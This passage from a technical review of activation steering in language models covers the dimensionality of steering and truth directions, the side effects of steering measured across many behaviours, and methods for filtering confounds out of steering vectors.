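Suppose a model shows a behaviour whenever the sum of two activation coordinates exceeds 4. Ordinary prompts have the activation (0, 0), and prompts that call for the behaviour have (3, 3). Adding 5 along the first axis moves an ordinary prompt to (5, 0), which produces the behaviour. Setting the first coordinate of (3, 3) to zero gives (0, 3), which suppresses the behaviour.

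The second axis passes the same tests, although it is perpendicular to the first. So does every direction between the two. If v = (cos θ, sin θ), with θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the sums are

after adding 5v to (0, 0): 5(cos θ + sin θ) ≥ 5

after removing v from (3, 3): 3 − 3 sin 2θ ≤ 3

The steering dimensionality is one, because any of these directions is enough and a second dimension improves nothing. Yet the directions that work fill a two-dimensional region. These facts are compatible because steering dimensionality is the dimension of the smallest subspace that gives control, and there can be many such subspaces. Neither fact requires the directions to differ only by components in the null space.

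A small change to the example makes adding and removing give different dimension counts. Suppose the behaviour appears whenever either coordinate exceeds 1, and that some prompts have the activation (3, 0) and others (0, 3). Adding 5 along either axis is still enough to produce the behaviour. But suppressing it for both kinds of prompt requires removing two dimensions, because removing any single direction leaves at least one kind with a coordinate of 1.5 or more.

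Something similar may happen with refusal. If a model has several routes to a refusal, activating any one of them makes it refuse, but removing one leaves the others in place. That would fit the refusals that survived in Gemma. It might also explain why Wang and colleagues could produce general refusals in Llama but not suppress them, though a poorly chosen subspace would explain their result equally well.

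### Truth as a two-dimensional concept

Research on truth began with a different problem. Classifiers trained to separate true from false statements often failed when the statements contained the word "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. They approximate a statement's activation as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic and sentence form. The label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only for affirmative statements. With negated statements it runs the opposite way, so the false ones lie further along it than the true ones.

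For affirmative statements, the difference between true and false therefore lies along t_G + t_P. For negated statements, it lies along t_G − t_P. If we extract a direction from affirmative statements only and use it to score negated ones, the gap between true and false is proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

On negated statements, the direction ranks true statements above false ones if t_G is longer than t_P, does not separate them if the two vectors are equally long, and ranks false statements above true ones if t_P is longer.

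Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional structure in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B. A classifier that used t_G and corrected for polarity identified 95% of clear lies and truthful replies in role-playing scenarios, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. There were only 104 such replies, but the gap is large.

They had chosen layer 12 of Llama 3 8B because true and false statements were furthest apart there. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions at every layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G became dominant while t_P's share shrank. Poulis et al. conclude that the two dimensions reflect a transition in the model's processing rather than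 a fixed property of truth.

Their probes behaved much as the formula predicts. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, with false ones above true ones. In the middle layers it ranked them correctly. Steering with a truth vector extracted from affirmative statements at layer 7 might therefore push the model towards falsehood on negated statements, if later layers use these directions to produce the output.

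The near-equal shares at layer 12 also mean a small eigengap, so the data could determine the plane well but not the principal components within it. Bürger and colleagues found that the first component had a cosine of 0.87 with t_G and the second had a cosine of 0.93 with t_P, which correspond to angles of about 30 and 22 degrees. Some mixing between the two components would produce angles like these, but another possible reason is that principal components must be perpendicular and t_G and t_P may not be exactly so.

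Other work also suggests that the layer and the model matter. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared truth directions for statements with and without context in four models. The directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, but never coincided. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), the classifier that corrects for polarity stayed stable on logically complex statements in Gemma-2-9B, while an ordinary probe fluctuated from layer to layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that how well a probe transfers to negated statements depends more on the model than on the kind of probe.

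Even in later layers, t_G may not cover every kind of truth. At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, and tested it on statements about five cities. The probe scored a true statement higher than a false one with probability 0.57, barely above chance. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the layer contained information about their truth, but in a direction the first probe missed. The five-city statements are also longer, which may account for part of the failure.

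### Counting by variance and counting by control

The estimate that truth takes up two dimensions comes from counting the principal components that explain a large share of the variance. Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations of true statements and of false statements within each topic, subtracted the topic's overall average, and ran principal component analysis on the results. The first component explained about 60% of the variance when they used only affirmative statements. After they included negated statements, they needed two components to pass 60%. Adding statements that contain "and" or "or" produced no third large component.

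A count like this depends on which texts are analyzed. Affirmative statements alone would have suggested one dimension. Those statements also covered only six topics, and within each topic the averages for true and false statements are mirror images, so the analysis could not have found more than six dimensions even if more existed.

The variance along an axis is also a poor guide to how strongly the output responds to changes along it, as the proof by Ostrow and colleagues implies. Suppose activations have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along another, and the output depends on 0.1 times the first coordinate plus 2 times the second. The first axis holds 90% of the variance, but pushing one unit along it changes the output by only 0.1. The same push along the second changes it by 2, so a researcher who kept only the first axis would lose nearly all control over the output.

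Small components carry information about truth. After removing both t_G and t_P, Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false statements about cities, which suggests that some truth-related features are specific to a topic. These features explain too little of the variance to change the number of dimensions counted.

Such narrow directions may steer better than the general one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* isolates directions that identify true statements in every domain tested and others that work in only one. On 1,024 factual questions, steering a Llama model with 8 billion parameters along the single-domain directions raised the ratio of the probability of a right answer to that of a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the test favoured the narrow directions because it contained only factual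 questions, while the general direction had also picked up differences related to sycophancy. Still, a direction that detects truth well in many domains may not be useful for making a model more truthful.

Counting by control avoids this problem, but the result depends on which behaviour the researcher scores. One direction is enough to control whether Gemma refuses, and the components that distinguish the eleven directions of Joad and colleagues seem to have no effect on that. But those components count as part of refusal if the researcher also scores the reason Gemma gives. Changing the strength of a single direction mainly changes how often the model refuses, so an operator who wants Gemma to cite harm in some refusals and its own limits in others needs at least two directions.

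## What else changes when a model is steered?

Steering a model for one behaviour usually changes others. Nguyen and colleagues saw accuracy and coherence shift along with the behaviour they steered. These side effects can come from an error in the vector or from a real connection between behaviours. A more thorough answer, for instance, naturally contains more examples. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects across 67 behaviours and tried to predict them from the unsteered model.

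### Building a matrix of side effects

The 67 behaviours range from coding habits, such as adding security checks, to empathy, humour and caution about risky requests. For each one, Ong and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 contrastive pairs in Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They kept a vector only if steering with it reliably changed the target behaviour in the intended direction. That left 52 vectors in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. Behaviours without a working vector stayed in the study as possible side effects.

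A behaviour can change only if the prompt gives it a chance to appear, so the researchers used six sets of 16 prompts, including vague requests, coding problems and messages from upset users. For each vector, they found the widest range of steering strengths over which the text stayed coherent and picked five evenly spaced strengths within it. They generated four responses to every prompt at each strength, for a total of about 128,000 responses per model. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

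For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the ratings of behaviour j as the strength of vector i increased. Each entry in the cross-effect matrix is the average slope of these lines over the P = 96 prompts:

Mᵢⱼ = (1/P) Σ slopeᵢⱼₚ

The vectors have different usable ranges, so the size of an effect is the slope multiplied by the width wᵢ of the range:

Δᵢⱼ = wᵢ Mᵢⱼ

Suppose the rating for initiative rises steadily from 2 to 3 as the strength goes from −0.02 to 0.02. A strength of 0.02 means a push 2% as long as a typical activation. The slope is 25, the width is 0.04, and Δ is 1 point.

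Each model had more than 3,000 pairs of behaviours, so a 5% significance threshold would flag over 150 of them even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that at most about 5% of the flagged pairs should be false alarms.

The matrix is fairly reproducible. When the researchers rebuilt it from two separate halves of the prompts, the rankings of the entries had correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. A judge from another model family also ranked a sample of responses much as the first judge did, with a correlation of 0.93. Agreement with people was weaker. One human rater, who did not see the judge's scores, met the study's standard for agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours, so some columns of the matrix may measure something a little different from the labelled behaviour.

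### Many side effects, few patterns

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per vector on average. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for clearer explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, and steering for minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92. The number of side effects varied widely between vectors. In the same model, the vector for initiative affected 36 other behaviours and the one for detecting harmful intent affected 9.

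Steering along random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. This is roughly 30 times smaller than the median significant effect. The exact value of the change is uncertain because this control covered six cases with one random seed.

The side effects also resemble one another. A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix in all three models. It approximates each side effect by multiplying two numbers, one for how strongly the vector pushes towards elaboration and one for how strongly the behaviour responds. Vectors at one end of the pattern increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching and make answers less punchy and less minimal, while vectors at the other end do the reverse.

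Ong and colleagues checked whether the judge was just giving longer answers higher ratings. They estimated how each rating depends on length in unsteered text and removed that effect. The share of variance explained by the pattern then rose from 71% to 76%. A length bias in the judge therefore can't explain the pattern, although the vectors that push hardest towards elaboration also lengthen the text.

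In unsteered responses, the leading pattern explains only 9% to 10% of the variance in ratings, so the pattern under steering does not merely reflect how the 67 behaviours normally go together. Steering seems to bring out a shared response that is much less visible in ordinary text. Similarly, the five agent vectors in the 35-billion-parameter model mostly changed how readily it acted on its own. Either the vectors share a component, or the later layers produce the same change from many different vectors.

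About half of the individual significant effects come mostly from something other than the shared pattern, and at least 80% keep their sign when the pattern is removed. An operator who corrected only for elaboration would still have many side effects to deal with.

### Why cosine similarity is a poor safety check

The cosine similarity between a new vector and the vectors for other behaviours is a poor predictor of side effects on those behaviours. Ong and colleagues tested this by predicting the effects for behaviours left out of the fit. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best of several variants reached 23%, but the best variant differed between models, so a researcher would need the measured matrix to know which one to use.

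Side effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering for disclosure of uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. The cosine between two concept directions, like any symmetric measure, gives the same prediction for both effects, so it must get one of the signs wrong in these pairs.

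It helps to separate what pushes a behaviour from what the behaviour responds to. Suppose activations have two coordinates, x and y, and the ratings change as follows:

thoroughness = x − 0.5y

disclosure = 0.5x + y

The vector (1, 0) raises thoroughness by 1, so it is a working vector for thoroughness, but it also raises disclosure by 0.5. The vector (0, 1) raises disclosure by 1 and lowers thoroughness by 0.5. Because the two vectors are perpendicular, someone relying on a cosine check would wrongly predict that neither has a side effect on the other concept. Ong and colleagues cite earlier work on personality traits in which making the steering vectors perpendicular also failed to stop them from interfering with each other.

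But asymmetry explains only a small part of the failure. In the 18% to 26% of pairs with opposite signs, a symmetric measure can still get one of the two signs right, and it can get both right in all the other pairs. It could therefore in principle be right about 87% to 91% of the signs. Cosine similarity falls well short of that, probably because it ignores how the later layers respond to each direction.

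Several studies have found that steering for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safety behaviour, so some researchers check a new vector's cosine with the refusal direction. If this check worked, vectors with a higher cosine would increase refusal more. Ong and colleagues found correlations of −0.09, −0.10 and −0.02 between the cosine and the change in refusal. With about 50 vectors per model, a weak positive relation is still possible, but their confidence intervals exclude correlations above about 0.2. A low cosine is therefore not evidence that a vector is safe.

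Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similar weakness in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj steered for each of seven behaviours at seven depths in each model and measured the effect on the other six behaviours. Cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect, so it helped somewhat to predict which way a behaviour would move. It barely helped to predict how far, with a correlation of 0.04 once the signs were ignored. The size of the effect depended much more on depth. The average change in probability was about 0.036 at 42% of the way through the model, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths.

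### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It needs only the steering vector and between 1,288 and 2,039 rated responses from the unsteered model:

1. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe rⱼ that predicts the behaviour's rating from activations at a later layer.
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the layer where the steering vector will be added.
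3. Multiply the steering vector by W to estimate how the push will look at the later layer, and score the result with the probe.

The forecast is

M̂ᵢⱼ = rⱼ · (W vᵢ)

Swapping i and j gives rᵢ · (W vⱼ), which can have a different size and sign. In the two-coordinate example, with W leaving activations unchanged, the probe for disclosure is (0.5, 1) and the probe for thoroughness is (1, −0.5). These probes give the correct forecasts, 0.5 and −0.5. The method can also forecast effects on behaviours that have no working steering vector, because it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour.

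To test the forecast, the researchers compared the predicted and measured rankings of side effects for behaviours they had left out. For new steering vectors, the forecast's average rank correlation was between 0.35 and 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 affected behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably. On all 67, the forecast's correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

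In the headline result, the method correctly predicted whether an effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68% of cases in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen, counting only the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Ordinary cosine similarity was right for 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top tenth, and the differences between the two methods are small enough to be due to chance. The method's advantage over cosine similarity is clearer in ranking the effects than in predicting their signs.

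It is also a poor way to find the most affected behaviours. Its top tenth contained only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects, although it got the sign right for at least 90% of those. Some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering, so their average response to other vectors predicts the size of an effect better. Computing those averages requires many steering experiments, but an operator who has them can better choose what to test first.

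Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Replacing W vᵢ with the change in activations measured by steering the model raised the correlation noticeably only in Gemma-3-12B, from 0.39 to 0.45. When the researchers instead trained new read-outs on the measured effects of other steering vectors, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later activations therefore contain much of the information needed to predict side effects, but probes trained on ordinary text don't capture it. Steering may move the activations into regions where these probes are no longer reliable.

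### How far a model can be steered

An operator may accept some side effects if they stay within a limit. Raj describes this trade-off as a behaviour–capability frontier, the largest change in the target behaviour possible for a given loss of general ability. He steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and corrigibility, in four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). He steered each behaviour up and down in each model, which gives 56 combinations.

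For each combination, he first chose the layer with the strongest effect on the behaviour. He then tried a range of strengths and measured accuracy on MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). A strength was acceptable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit on all three tests. He picked the acceptable strength with the largest effect. If no useful strength was acceptable, he chose no steering. He then tested his choice on new questions without further adjustment.

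| Allowed loss of accuracy | Combinations with any steering | Behaviour and accuracy both held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

The effect on the target behaviour was nearly the same on new questions, averaging 0.124 in probability, compared with 0.125 on the questions used to choose the strength. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 combinations still changed the behaviour, so nearly all the failures came from the accuracy tests.

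Some of those failures probably occurred because the tests were small, not because steering did real damage. If steering changed 4% of 1,500 answers, half for the better and half for the worse, the average change in score would be zero, but the confidence interval would still extend to a loss of about one point. Raj acknowledges that the strictest limit is sensitive to this uncertainty.

Models that stayed within the limit on the three tests also got worse at other tasks. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, though the test had only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose by 6.6%. The increase tended to be larger for longer pushes (rank correlation 0.82).

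The multiple-choice results also carried over unevenly to free text. For sycophancy, the average rating was 1.35 out of 4 when steering down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steering up. For hallucination, it was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 when steering either up or down. Steering meant to reduce hallucination may thus increase it, which suggests that the direction doesn't simply control how much the model hallucinates. Another language model produced these ratings, and Raj didn't check them against human ones.

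### Side effects across methods and languages

Two estimates of a direction can work about equally well on the target and still have different side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared five steering methods on 18 datasets in three models in *SteeringSafety*. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B to make fewer unsupported claims about the world, both a principal component and a difference of means worked well. But the principal component also reduced how often the model contradicted the text it was given, while the difference of means increased it. The two methods used different prompt formats and steered different tokens, so the directions may not fully explain the different side effects.

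Siu and colleagues measured side effects by the root-mean-square change in scores on everything except the target, which keeps increases and decreases from cancelling. Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Scores for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation, and for moral and political judgments changed by an average of over 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the two other models. Checking only reasoning benchmarks would therefore miss most of the side effects.

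Some changes went in opposite directions in different models. Steering against contradictions of the given text made Gemma-2-2B agree more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama-3.1-8B agree more often with right-leaning ones. The changes were largest when the researchers dropped a filter that normally rejects settings if they change the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Dropping it made steering more effective for some targets but often more than doubled the side effects.

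Side effects also depend on the language of the prompt. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from English text and then steered Gemma-2-2B on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Vectors computed by difference of means raised the concept rating as much in these languages as in English, but they lowered relevance and fluency more than twice as much, by 0.61 and 0.58 points. Testing for side effects in one language can therefore badly understate the damage in another, even when the intended effect is equally strong in both.

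Weak steering sometimes improved performance on other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, small pushes along some concept directions raised accuracy on MMLU, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If any small disturbance had helped, the reversed pushes should have helped too, so these side effects must depend on what the direction represents.

### Which errors in a direction are costly

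If a vector is about 82 degrees off the intended direction and the operator raises the strength to compensate, the push along the error is 7.5 times the intended push. If the error points in a random direction, the test by Ong and colleagues suggests that even a push that large would change the ratings by only about 0.007 points. A random error therefore seems to have little effect beyond requiring extra strength.

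Yang and colleagues found something similar with vectors made from randomly labelled texts. In Gemma-2-2B, these lowered relevance by about 0.01 points and fluency by less than 0.01 in English. But a difference of means between random groups tends to be short, and it isn't clear that they scaled these vectors to the length of the real ones. They also chose each method's strength using a score that penalises damage.

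An error in a steering vector has much larger side effects if it lies along a direction to which many behaviours respond. Suppose a vector for honesty is off by 32 degrees towards the direction for minimal answers. At full strength, the push towards minimal answers is 62% of the push towards honesty. Steering deliberately for minimal answers lowers the use of examples by 0.92 points, so the error would lower it by about 0.57 if the honesty and minimal-answer vectors have the same usable range and their effects add up. Two vectors with the same cosine to the true direction can therefore have side effects that differ by a factor of 50 or more.

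Real estimation errors are probably more harmful than random directions. The error in a difference of means is the average of individual pairs' deviations from the true mean, so it lies mostly in directions along which the pair differences vary. The model also uses those directions on real text. Raj's control experiments fit this. In 109 steering settings, he compared the real vector with 20 random vectors and 20 made from the same contrastive pairs with randomly swapped labels, all of the same length. At least one random vector matched the real vector's effect on the target in only 4 settings, while at least one label-swapped vector did in 30.

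The length of the random vectors also matters in such comparisons. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B with 320 random vectors, each scaled to disturb next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as a real vector against sycophancy did. On average, the random vectors had 26.5% of the real vector's effect. Random vectors are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so if the model responded linearly, their average effect would be close to zero. The result suggests that a large enough disturbance reduces sycophancy in this model whatever its direction. Raj found almost no average effect when he matched random vectors the same way, but he steered both up and down and counted changes in the intended direction, so a general shift in one direction would largely have cancelled out.

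Luo and colleagues also tested 640 vectors that kept more of the structure of the real data. Some lay among the leading principal components of the activations, and the others came from contrastive pairs with randomly swapped labels. Across all the vectors, those with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect on sycophancy, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. A vector can therefore be far from the real one and still have most of its effect on the target behaviour. These tests covered one behaviour at one layer and didn't measure side effects, which might differ between the vectors.

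The cross-effect matrix can't show how many side effects come from such errors. If the vector for thoroughness makes answers include more examples, the vector may contain an error, the thorough texts used to build it may have had more examples, or thoroughness and examples may really be linked in the model. Some operators would count examples as part of being thorough, so they wouldn't consider this a side effect.

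The matrix's reproducibility doesn't help here either, because Ong and colleagues tested the same vectors on both halves of the prompts. A badly estimated vector would produce the same unwanted effects in each half. Rebuilding every vector from new contrastive pairs would separate out the side effects of sampling error, since those should change from one set of pairs to the next. The effects of confounds and of real links would both remain. Telling them apart requires data in which the researcher controls the confound, as in the experiment that plants a topic in the contrastive pairs.

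## Can a contaminated direction be cleaned?

The most direct way to measure how much harm a confound does is to introduce one deliberately. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues did this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench and sorted the training instructions into five topics by clustering their activations. They then built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

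For each concept, they made a steering vector by subtracting the grand mean, which is the average of all the concepts' mean activations, from the target concept's own mean. On the skewed data, this vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic. Even if everything else in the vector belonged to the intended concept, the push along the topic would be 1.6 times the push along the concept. The researchers then tried two repairs. One filters the vector without using any topic labels. The other, which they call the oracle, uses the labels to find the topic direction u and deletes it:

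v′ = v − (v · u)u

| Training data | Vector | Cosine with the topic | AxBench score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural topics | Unfiltered | | 0.565 |
| Mostly one topic | Unfiltered | 0.849 | 0.306 |
| Mostly one topic | Filtered | 0.071 | 0.543 |
| Mostly one topic | Topic deleted | 0 | 0.583 |

The planted topic lowered the unfiltered vector's score by 46%. Deleting the topic direction restored the score, so the extra component was unwanted and the rest of the vector was intact. The filter recovered about 86% of what the oracle did, and with only ten concepts, the difference may be due to chance. On the data with natural topics, the filtered vector scored about 0.62 and the unfiltered vector 0.565, which suggests that ordinary training data contain unwanted components too.

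### How the filter works

The method is called contrastive covariance steering. It rests on the idea that a confound such as topic also varies among texts about other concepts, while the target concept varies mainly in its own texts. For each concept c, the researcher computes a scatter matrix around the grand mean:

S_c = Σ_c + δ_c δ_cᵀ

Σ_c is the covariance matrix of the concept's activations and δ_c is the concept's mean minus the grand mean. Along any direction, S_c gives the average squared distance of the concept's activations from the grand mean. The researcher then subtracts the average scatter of the other concepts, S̄, from the scatter of the target, S_t:

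A = S_t − r S̄

The number r sets how heavily the other concepts count. The leading eigenvectors of A are the directions along which the target's activations lie far from the grand mean and those of the other concepts lie close to it. The researcher keeps the first k of them as the columns of a matrix W and projects the target's mean difference onto the subspace they span:

v = W Wᵀ δ_t

Suppose the first of two coordinates carries the concept and the second carries the topic. The target's texts are mostly about one topic, so its mean lies at (1, 2) from the grand mean, with a variance of 1 along each axis. The other concepts cover all topics, so their average scatter is 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second. Keeping one eigenvector gives these results:

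| r | Direction of the filtered vector | Angle from the concept axis | Cosine with the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 63° | 0.89 |
| 1 | (1, 0.35) | 19° | 0.33 |
| 2 | (1, 0.15) | 9° | 0.15 |

With r = 0 the other concepts don't count and the vector keeps its original direction. As r grows, the topic disappears from it.

The filter works here only because the other concepts vary a lot along the topic axis. If their scatter were 1 along both axes, the filtered vector would be (1, 2) at every value of r. This could happen if one person wrote all the texts for the target concept and another wrote the texts for all the other concepts. The writer's style would then distinguish the target texts just as the concept does, and the filter would keep both.

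The filter can also remove too much. Fear, anger and surprise may all involve high arousal, so a filter that compares fear with other emotions could delete a real part of fear. Xenos and colleagues chose r separately for each of seven emotions in three models, and in 5 of these 21 cases the best value was 0, which switches the comparison off. This is consistent with related concepts being poor references, although other values of r may have worked almost as well.

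### Results on ordinary data

Xenos and colleagues compared their method with six other ways of steering in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Besides AxBench, they used tests of personality traits, emotions and truthfulness. Their method beat the other six in all 12 combinations of model and test, but prompting was still the best method on AxBench:

| AxBench score | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
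| No steering | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Best of the six other steering methods | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Prompting | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

On the other three tests, the filtered vectors beat prompting in every model. The truthfulness score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can raise its score by declining fewer questions. For example, the unsteered Qwen said it had no comment when asked who really collects baby teeth from under a pillow, but with the filtered vector it explained that the fairies are a myth.

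The method has two settings, k and r, that plain difference of means lacks, and the researchers tuned them for each concept. Fixing them at k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept lowered the AxBench scores by 0.14 to 0.19, but the scores were still higher than those of the other steering methods, so tuning explains only part of the advantage.

Roughly half of the improvement on AxBench came from subtracting a better reference, the grand mean. The total gain over difference of means was 0.36 to 0.47, but projection added only 0.17 to 0.19 to the score of a vector that already used the grand mean. If Xenos and colleagues used the original AxBench texts, ordinary difference of means would have picked up the change of writer between positive and negative texts, and averaging over many concepts would have mostly cancelled it.

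The filter needs only a few other concepts for comparison. In a separate test with 20 target concepts, adding 5 to 10 other concepts to the concept-free texts gave most of the benefit. The score peaked with 20 added concepts and was lower with 50. The method also needs enough texts per concept to estimate the scatter matrices, so it is less suitable when examples are scarce.

Multiplying a vector by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into token scores shows which tokens the vector favours. For a concept about handling dates in computer code, the difference of means in Qwen gave high scores to "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". The filtered vector gave high scores to pieces of code such as "=datetime" and ".strftime". This is only one example, and the tokens with high scores may not be the ones the model writes when steered with the vector.

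Human ratings supported the ranking of methods. Twenty-three people rated 296 responses without knowing which method had produced them, and they preferred the filtered vector to each of three other steering methods on most instructions. But they found responses steered with it less fluent than unsteered text on about 33% of instructions and less relevant on about 41%.

The filter seems to help most when an operator steers for a long time. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen on five concepts, the share of replies that were fluent and showed the concept fell from 93% to 80% with the filtered vector, from 91% to 71% with an instruction in the system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with difference of means, which produced repetitive loops.

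### Are the filter's own eigenvectors well determined?

The matrix A comes from a sample, so its eigenvectors can be unstable in the same way as principal components. Subtracting the scatter of other concepts doesn't prevent this, and it adds their sampling errors to the target's.

Projecting onto 32 eigenvectors makes the problem much smaller. The projection depends only on the subspace they span, so turning them within it changes nothing. If R is any rotation of the 32 eigenvectors among themselves, then

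(WR)(WR)ᵀ = W R Rᵀ Wᵀ = W Wᵀ

The mean difference δ_t, which doesn't depend on an eigengap, then determines which direction within the subspace to use.

The gap between the 32nd and 33rd eigenvalues still matters and may well be tiny, but swapping their eigenvectors by mistake affects only a small part of the vector. Suppose the mean difference has length 1 and a component of 0.1 along each of these two eigenvectors. If noise swaps them, the filtered vector loses one component of 0.1 and gains the other, and the old and new vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

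With k = 1, this protection disappears. Projecting the mean difference onto a single eigenvector gives a multiple of that eigenvector, so the mean difference affects only the steering vector's sign and length. When Xenos and colleagues tuned k for 50 AxBench concepts in three models, they chose a single eigenvector in 36 of the 150 cases and 32 eigenvectors in only 15. In the 36 single-eigenvector cases, the steering vector is exactly as unstable as the leading eigenvector of A.

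A larger k weakens the filtering, because each extra eigenvector lets through another part of the original vector, possibly including a confound. An operator can avoid this by keeping k at 32 and tuning only r, which lowered the average AxBench score by just 0.03 in Llama and 0.02 in Gemma.

### Removing noise with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, the networks that break activations into candidate features, approximate each activation as a weighted sum of a few feature directions:

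h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is its activity, which is zero for most features, and b is a constant. Many features seem to have a recognisable meaning, such as urgency or apology, so a researcher could in principle keep the relevant ones and delete the rest.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, select features by statistics. They score each feature by how much its average activity differs between positive and negative texts, divided by how much the activity varies within each group. They multiply the activity of the top features by a factor m between 10 and 100, leave the others unchanged, and rebuild the activations. Then they compute a steering vector in the usual way. Because they also add back whatever part of the activation the autoencoder failed to reproduce,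 the new difference of means is

v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ (āⱼ⁺ − āⱼ⁻) dⱼ

where the sum runs over the selected features, and āⱼ⁺ and āⱼ⁻ are a feature's average activities on positive and negative texts. The formula shows that the method deletes nothing. It makes the selected features so large that the rest of the vector matters less.

Amplifying the features that score highly for a concept can reduce the effect of sampling noise, but not of a consistent confound. Suppose a vector contains equal amounts of the concept and random noise. Multiplying the concept by 20 makes the noise a twentieth of the concept's size. But if the vector contains, instead of noise, a topic that appears in 90% of the positive texts, the topic's features will also score highly. The method will multiply the topic by 20 too, so the vector will still contain equal amounts of both.

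In Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised the average success rate of difference of means over six concepts from 19% to 26%. The gains ranged from 2 percentage points for corrigibility to 16 for political speech. Linear probes gained 9 points on average. Each success rate comes from 50 prompts, so a gain of 2 points is one more successful response. Zhao and colleagues also tried up to 35 combinations of m and the number of features, settings that the ordinary vector doesn't have, so some of the improvement may come from picking the best of many attempts. As a check, they amplified the features they had not selected. Success usually fell but sometimes stayed about the same, which suggests that the selection missed some useful features.

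With few examples, statistics of this kind often select features for punctuation or common words. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, therefore select features by meaning. They start with the features that are more active on the positive texts and give a short description of each one to GPT-4o-mini, which judges whether it is relevant to the target behaviour. They subtract the irrelevant features. They also search the autoencoder's full list for relevant features that the training texts missed, and add those:

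v′ = α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful

The test covered five behaviours in Llama-3-8B, with 50 contrastive pairs for each. On average, GPT-4o-mini labelled 104 features per vector as irrelevant and fewer than 8 as relevant.

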